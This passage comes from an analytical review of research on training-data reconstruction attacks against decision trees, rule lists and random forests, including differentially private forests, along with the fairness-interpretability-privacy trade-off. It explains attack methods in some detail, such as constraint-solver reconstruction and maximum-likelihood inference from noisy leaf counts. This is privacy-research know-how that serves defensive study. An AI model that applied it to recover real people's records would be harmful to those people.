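A low value of the measure doesn't mean that an attacker can learn a particular person's data. Suppose a tree's only test is on a yes/no column and splits the training records in half. The attacker can fill in that column for every row of the reconstructed table, which counts as a leak under the measure. But the attacker can't tell which row belongs to a particular woman, so her value is still equally likely to be yes or no, as the attacker assumed before seeing the tree.

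The measure assumes that each row's rule is known. For five named people whose rules are unknown, there are 30 ways to assign two to the first rule, two to the second and one to the default. This adds log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, to the uncertainty in the example. The total rises to 11.7 bits out of 15, so the remaining uncertainty is about 0.78 instead of 0.45. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, also find that a single small tree leaks little, using a measure that doesn't make this assumption.

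An attacker with some outside knowledge can do better. In the example, suppose the attacker knows that somebody in the training data has attribute A and the label "no". Only the second rule covered people with that label, so the attacker can infer that C is true and B is false. However, the same reasoning works for anybody to whom the model gives a "no", whether or not they were in the training data, because the published rule and their own result together expose them.

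The attack on the 2010 census also needed outside knowledge. Abowd and colleagues matched their reconstructed records to a separate file of names by census block, sex and age, which let them add each person's race and ethnicity. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) treats reconstructing records as the first step of an attack and matching them to people as the second, each with its own success rate. Matching would be much harder with the trees trained on Adult, where about 17 of the 24 columns are still unknown for the average record and the known ones are those that happened to help predict income.

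Muralidhar argued that when many reconstructions are possible, a claim about a named person needs all or most of them to agree. Reconstructions from decision trees and rule lists partly meet this standard. They all agree on the cells that the model tested, but usually not on which people those cells belong to.

Ferry and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use the possible worlds to test whether somebody was in the training data. If the person's profile appears in none of them, the person certainly wasn't. With a tree, this test would seldom rule anyone out, because every profile leads to some leaf and every leaf normally holds at least one training record. The attacker would also need the person's label. In the five-person example, somebody with A and C but not B, and with the label "yes", can't have been in the data, because the second rule covers everybody with that profile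 and both of its training records have the label "no".

### Does the measure bound every attacker?

Ferry and colleagues say that their approach can be seen as an upper bound on what any attacker with exactly the same information could reconstruct. Every possible world fits the model equally well, so without further information nobody can tell which is real. In the example, an attacker's best chance of guessing the whole table correctly is 1 in 108.

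This is correct, but "exactly the same information" excludes things a real attacker would probably know, such as the learning algorithm. Suppose it always returns the shortest of the most accurate rule lists. If C were false for both people under the first rule, a list with the single rule "if C, predict no; otherwise, predict yes" would be right about all five people, and the algorithm would have returned that instead. An attacker who knows this can discard at least 27 of the 108 possible worlds. An attacker can learn something similar from a greedy algorithm, since each test it chose must have scored at least as well as every alternative. Ferry and colleagues mention both possibilities but leave them for future work, so their results apply regardless of the algorithm.

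The measure also leaves out what an attacker may know about the population. Like the 2012 method, it treats all the remaining possibilities as equally likely. If a tree shows that a row belongs to a husband, the attacker can fill in the person's sex even if the tree never tests it, but the measure still counts that column as completely unknown. The attacker may therefore get much closer to the real table than the measure implies. The bound also applies only to recovering the entire table, and an attacker may care about only one cell. In the five-record example, the chance of guessing every record is below 1%, but the attacker can be certain of A and B for two of the rows.

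The measure assumes that the attacker knows the exact number of training records in each leaf or rule, but an organisation could remove these counts before publishing the model, or add noise to them, as differential privacy requires. Ferry and colleagues warn that with noisy counts, the real table might not be among the possible worlds, and suggest that an attacker would have to model the noise. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) found that noise weakens reconstruction but does not necessarily prevent it.

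## Releasing many trees, and how far differential privacy protects, from 2024

A single decision tree or rule list leaves most of its training data unknown, because it applies only a few tests to each person. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often 100, all trained on the same people. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024), Ferry, Ricardo Fukasawa, Timothée Pascal and Thibaut Vidal, working without Gambs, show that the trees' leaf counts can together reveal the entire training set.

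### How trees constrain one another

Suppose three people have three yes/no attributes, A, B and C, and an organisation publishes three small trees with the number of people in each leaf. Every leaf holds one person:

- Tree 1 tests A, then B if A is true. One person lacks A, one has A but not B, and one has both.
- Tree 2 tests B, then C if B is false. One person has B, one has C but not B, and one has neither.
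- Tree 3 tests C, then A if C is false. One person has C, one has A but not C, and one has neither.

Sixteen tables fit tree 1 alone. Tree 2 shows that only one person has B, so the person who lacks A must lack B too. It also shows that exactly one of the two people without B has C, which leaves four tables. Tree 3 shows that only one person has C, so the person with both A and B can't have it. It also shows that someone has neither A nor C, which must be the person who lacks A, so only one table remains.

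For a real forest, a constraint solver does this reasoning. Its unknowns are every cell of the table and the leaf that each person reaches in each tree. Everyone in a leaf must have the attribute values that lead there, and the number with each label must match the published count. The solver tries a value, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, but real forests contain so much overlapping information that the solver usually finds a solution.

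Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues trained forests on 100 records at a time from Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan. They matched each reconstruction's rows to the real rows so that as few cells as possible differed, and counted the share of cells that still differed as the error. When every tree used all 100 records, the error fell to zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver took between 100 and 200 seconds on average.

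Software for random forests often gives each tree a bootstrap sample instead, which here means 100 random draws, with replacement, from the 100 records. Each person is missing from about 37% of the trees and appears more than once in some others, so the attacker no longer knows whom the counts cover. The solver searches for the most probable combination of table and samples. It recovered about 90% to 95% of the cells, while random guessing gets 74% to 79% under the same scoring. "Completely" in the title therefore applies only without bootstrap sampling. When the team supplied a good estimate of how often each person reached each leaf, the error fell close to zero again, so most of the protection comes from hiding who was in which sample.

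The attack without bootstrap sampling also worked on larger tables. On COMPAS it recovered 1,500 records without error in about two hours. The running time grew roughly as the number of records to the power 1.7, so all 7,206 records would take about 30 hours if the trend held. On the other two datasets the tests stopped at 750 and 500 records because the solver's software interface could not handle larger tables.

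### One small tree and many alternatives

A single readable tree carries limited information about its training data, so these results don't mean that it is dangerous. Hsu and colleagues prove that this information is at most roughly the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of attributes, because there are only so many trees of a given size. For example, a tree with eight leaves has seven tests. If there are 20 yes/no attributes, choosing the tests takes 7 × log₂ 20, or about 30 bits, and the shape and the eight predictions take about 17 more, for a total of about 47 bits. A table of 100 people with the same attributes can hold 2,000 bits.

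Their bound covers the tests and predictions but not the leaf counts, which Ferry and colleagues' attacker also sees. There are about 2⁶¹ ways to divide 100 people among eight leaves and two labels, so the counts add at most about 61 bits. A tree published with its counts therefore still carries at most about 100 bits, or 5% of the table. The 2023 measure of remaining uncertainty would put the leak at 15% if everybody goes through three tests, because it assumes the attacker knows which leaf each row belongs to.

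Twenty such trees could in principle carry 2,000 bits, so the bound soon stops being reassuring. An organisation might release that many even without building a forest, because many different trees often predict almost equally well and a company might show several of them to a regulator to justify its choice. Hsu and colleagues trained such sets of trees on 100 records and ran the 2024 attack on up to 200 trees from each set. Reconstruction error was lower when they picked the trees whose predictions differed most from one another than when they picked trees resembling the most accurate one, because similar trees mostly repeat the same information.

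The claim that interpretable models leak their training data therefore needs qualifying, because one small tree reveals only a few facts with certainty. The near-total reconstructions need either a large forest, which is hard to read, or a large collection of readable trees.

Hsu and colleagues also argue that releasing many near-optimal models need not make it easier to tell whether a particular person was in the data, because changing one record barely changes which models are near-optimal. This stability is weaker than differential privacy, because one person's record can still push a model over the accuracy limit, just as it can with a fairness limit.

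### Adding noise to the leaf counts

In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025), Alice Gorgé, Ferry, Gambs and Vidal test whether differential privacy stops the forest attack. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. They target a training method from 2012 that chooses every test in the trees at random, independently of the data. Only the leaf counts depend on the records, so the method adds random noise to each count and drops the decimals.

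Each tree contains counts of the same people, so the total privacy budget ε is divided among the trees. With m trees, each gets ε/m, and the noise in each count has an average size of about m/ε. The counts within a tree don't divide the budget further, because each person appears in only one of them. With ten trees and a budget of 1, the noise averages about 10 people per count. A full tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves with two counts each, one per label, so 100 people give an average true count of about 1.6.

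The attacker sees the tests, the noisy counts and the budget, and looks for the table that most probably produced them. Write Δ for the noise that a candidate table implies in one count. From the noise distribution that Gorgé and colleagues give, it follows that the most probable table is the one that minimises

Σ [(ε/m) |Δ| + (ln 2 if Δ is not zero)], summed over all counts.

The second term is there because cutting off the decimals turns all noise between −1 and 1 into zero, which makes zero more likely.

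Suppose there are ten people and two trees that test only attribute A. The first tree's noisy counts are 7 people with A and 5 without, and the second tree's are 4 and 6. If four people have A, the noise values are 3, −1, 0 and 0. If five people have it, they are 2, 0, −1 and 1. Ignoring signs, the noise adds up to 4 in both cases, and to more for any other number of people with A. The first case has more zeros, so the attacker concludes that four people have A. This reasoning also uses the attacker's knowledge that there are ten people, which means the first tree's total of 12 is wrong. Gorgé and colleagues show that the attack still works, with slightly higher errors, if the attacker has to estimate the number of people.

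### Why more trees can leak less

They used the same three datasets, again with 100 training records. They built forests of 1 to 30 trees, with depths of 3, 5 and 7 and privacy budgets from 0.1 to 30. They ran each combination five times and limited the solver to two hours per run. The table shows the average share of wrong cells on COMPAS for trees of depth 5. Random guessing gets a share of 0.21 wrong.

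| Trees | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

This version of COMPAS has 15 yes/no columns, so each table has 1,500 cells. With ten trees, the attacker gets about 240 of them wrong at a privacy budget of 1 and 105 at a budget of 5, compared with 315 for random guessing. The attack works less well on the other datasets. With ten trees of depth 5 and a budget of 1, the error is 0.19 on Adult and 0.24 on the credit data, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for random guessing.

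Extra trees help the attacker when there is no noise, but with noise they help only up to about five or ten trees, after which the error rises again. Gorgé and colleagues attribute this to the trees sharing one privacy budget. Splitting the budget among m trees multiplies the noise in each tree's counts by m. If all the trees had the same tests, the attacker could average their counts, but this would divide the noise only by √m, so the average would still be √m times noisier than a count from a single tree given the whole budget. Extra trees therefore help only while the information from their new tests outweighs the added noise.

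The time limit may also explain some of the rise. With 30 trees, the error drops from 0.25 to 0.09 when the budget goes from 5 to 10, while with 20 trees it hardly changes. For the largest forests, the solver sometimes found no solution in two hours. An attacker with more time might do better, so large forests may appear safe partly because computing power was limited.

### Do only useless forests resist?

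According to the abstract, the only forests that fully resist the attack predict no better than a constant classifier, which gives everybody the same prediction. Vidal and Ferry repeat this in slightly softer form in their 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. But the detailed results of the 2025 study include a few exceptions. Some forests with 1, 20 or 30 trees predicted better than a constant classifier and gave the attacker no advantage over random guessing. The study measures accuracy on the training records, so it's unclear how well these forests would predict for new people.

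It is also unclear whether the exceptions are safe. A single tree of depth 3 on COMPAS gave an error of 0.25 even at a budget of 30, where the counts are almost exact. Correct information about the table can't make a careful attacker do worse than random guessing. The solver presumably filled the many untested cells with values that happened to match the real rows poorly. An error above the random baseline therefore doesn't prove that a forest leaked nothing.

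An error below the baseline doesn't prove that the forest exposed any particular person. The random guesser treats all values of an attribute as equally likely, but many real attributes are skewed. If 10% of people have some attribute, tossing a coin for each person is wrong half the time, while always answering "no" is wrong 10% of the time. Pairing the rows changes these numbers but not the basic problem. Even noisy counts reveal roughly how common each attribute is, so the attacker could beat the random guesser by learning only about the population.

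A better comparison would be with 100 other records from the same dataset. If those records matched the training data as well as the reconstruction did, the forest would have revealed little about the people it was trained on. Gorgé and colleagues don't report this comparison. It matters most for results such as 0.16 at a budget of 1, and less for the 2024 attack without noise, because knowing how common each attribute is wouldn't be enough to recover 100 records without error.

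The small training sets probably make differential privacy seem to reduce accuracy more than it has to. Gorgé and colleagues justify using 100 records partly on the grounds that forests trained on more did not generalise better. But for ordinary forests on COMPAS, accuracy on new records in the 2024 experiments rose from 58% with 100 training records to 65% with 1,500. Private forests should gain even more from extra records, because the noise in a count doesn't grow with the number of people. With 10,000 people and a budget of 0.1, the noise is as large relative to the counts as it is with 100 people and a budget of 10. A bank with many customers could probably train a useful forest on a budget that made the forests in this study useless. With 10,000 people instead of 100 and trees of the same size, the attacker would also have to fill in 100 times as many cells from the same number of counts.

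### What differential privacy promises

Gorgé and colleagues write that differential privacy does not, at least directly, provide theoretical protection against reconstruction. That claim is too strong for small budgets. Suppose an attacker knows the whole table except for one yes/no value and considers both answers equally likely. Changing the value amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the published forest can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The attacker's chance of being right is at most 55% with a budget of 0.1 and 88% with a budget of 1. With a budget of 5 it can exceed 99.9%, so accurate reconstruction at that budget doesn't contradict the guarantee.

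Differential privacy protects individual records, not patterns across the whole population. For example, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues tested an attack on forests with bootstrap sampling, which gives weak differential privacy. Knowing some columns of the table helped the attacker reconstruct the others, but knowing some rows hardly helped with the remaining rows.

Gorgé and colleagues emphasise that other factors matter besides the budget. At a budget of 5, the error on COMPAS ranges from 0.07 to 0.28 depending on the number and depth of the trees. They also discuss other designs without testing them. If each tree were trained on different people, the trees would not have to share the budget, and the attacker could gain nothing by comparing them. But each tree would learn from fewer people, so the noise would be larger relative to its counts. Some software publishes only the most common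 label in each leaf, which reveals less but may make the forest's predictions worse.

### Fairness, interpretability and privacy together

*Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Gambs co-wrote, traces the conflicts between fairness, interpretability and privacy to the need for accuracy. A model that gives everybody the same prediction is perfectly fair, easy to understand and private, but useless. An accurate model has to follow patterns in its training data closely, and each of the three goals limits how it can do so.

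Simplicity can make a model less fair, because a simpler model gives the same prediction to people whom a more complex one would tell apart. The survey cites a proof that for any non-trivial simplification that ignores group membership, some more complex model is both fairer and more accurate. The preprint, *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), called simplicity "fundamentally inconsistent" with statistical fairness, while the journal version says only that it can be inconsistent. But a readable model also makes unfairness easier to find. A company with an opaque model can offer explanations that look fair even though the model isn't, which is called fairwashing.

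Fairness and privacy conflict for small groups. To be fair, a model may have to fit a small group as closely as a large one, so each member of the small group has more influence on the model and is easier to detect in the training data. Differential privacy limits that influence, but studies of image and language models found that it reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. Withholding sensitive attributes can also make it harder to check for bias, as happened in 2019 when customers complained that Apple's credit card, whose algorithm did not use gender as an input, gave women lower limits.

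More data and better training methods can ease these conflicts. Ferry and colleagues cite a proof that the loss of fairness caused by differential privacy shrinks as the training set grows. They also describe FairDP, a method for training neural networks that computes a separate noisy update for each group and combines them so that every group contributes equally. In its developers' tests, FairDP improved some fairness measures by more than 65% and lowered accuracy by less than 4%. The journal version adds a study in which noise in the sensitive attributes slightly improved fairness on most measures and datasets, perhaps because it weakened the link between those attributes and the labels.

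Interpretability can also help privacy. Vidal and Ferry point out that a decision tree or rule list often needs only some of a person's attributes to make a prediction. A loan applicant could therefore disclose less than a typical neural network would require. This protects people who receive predictions, while the reconstruction attacks target the people in the training data.

To protect the training data as well, a developer can build differential privacy into an interpretable model, as Ly, Ferry, Huguet, Gambs and Aïvodji did for rule lists in 2024. A single list counts each person once, so the algorithm doesn't have to divide its privacy budget among many trees. But a short list of random rules would seldom predict well, so the algorithm has to choose rules based on the data, and each choice uses up part of the budget.
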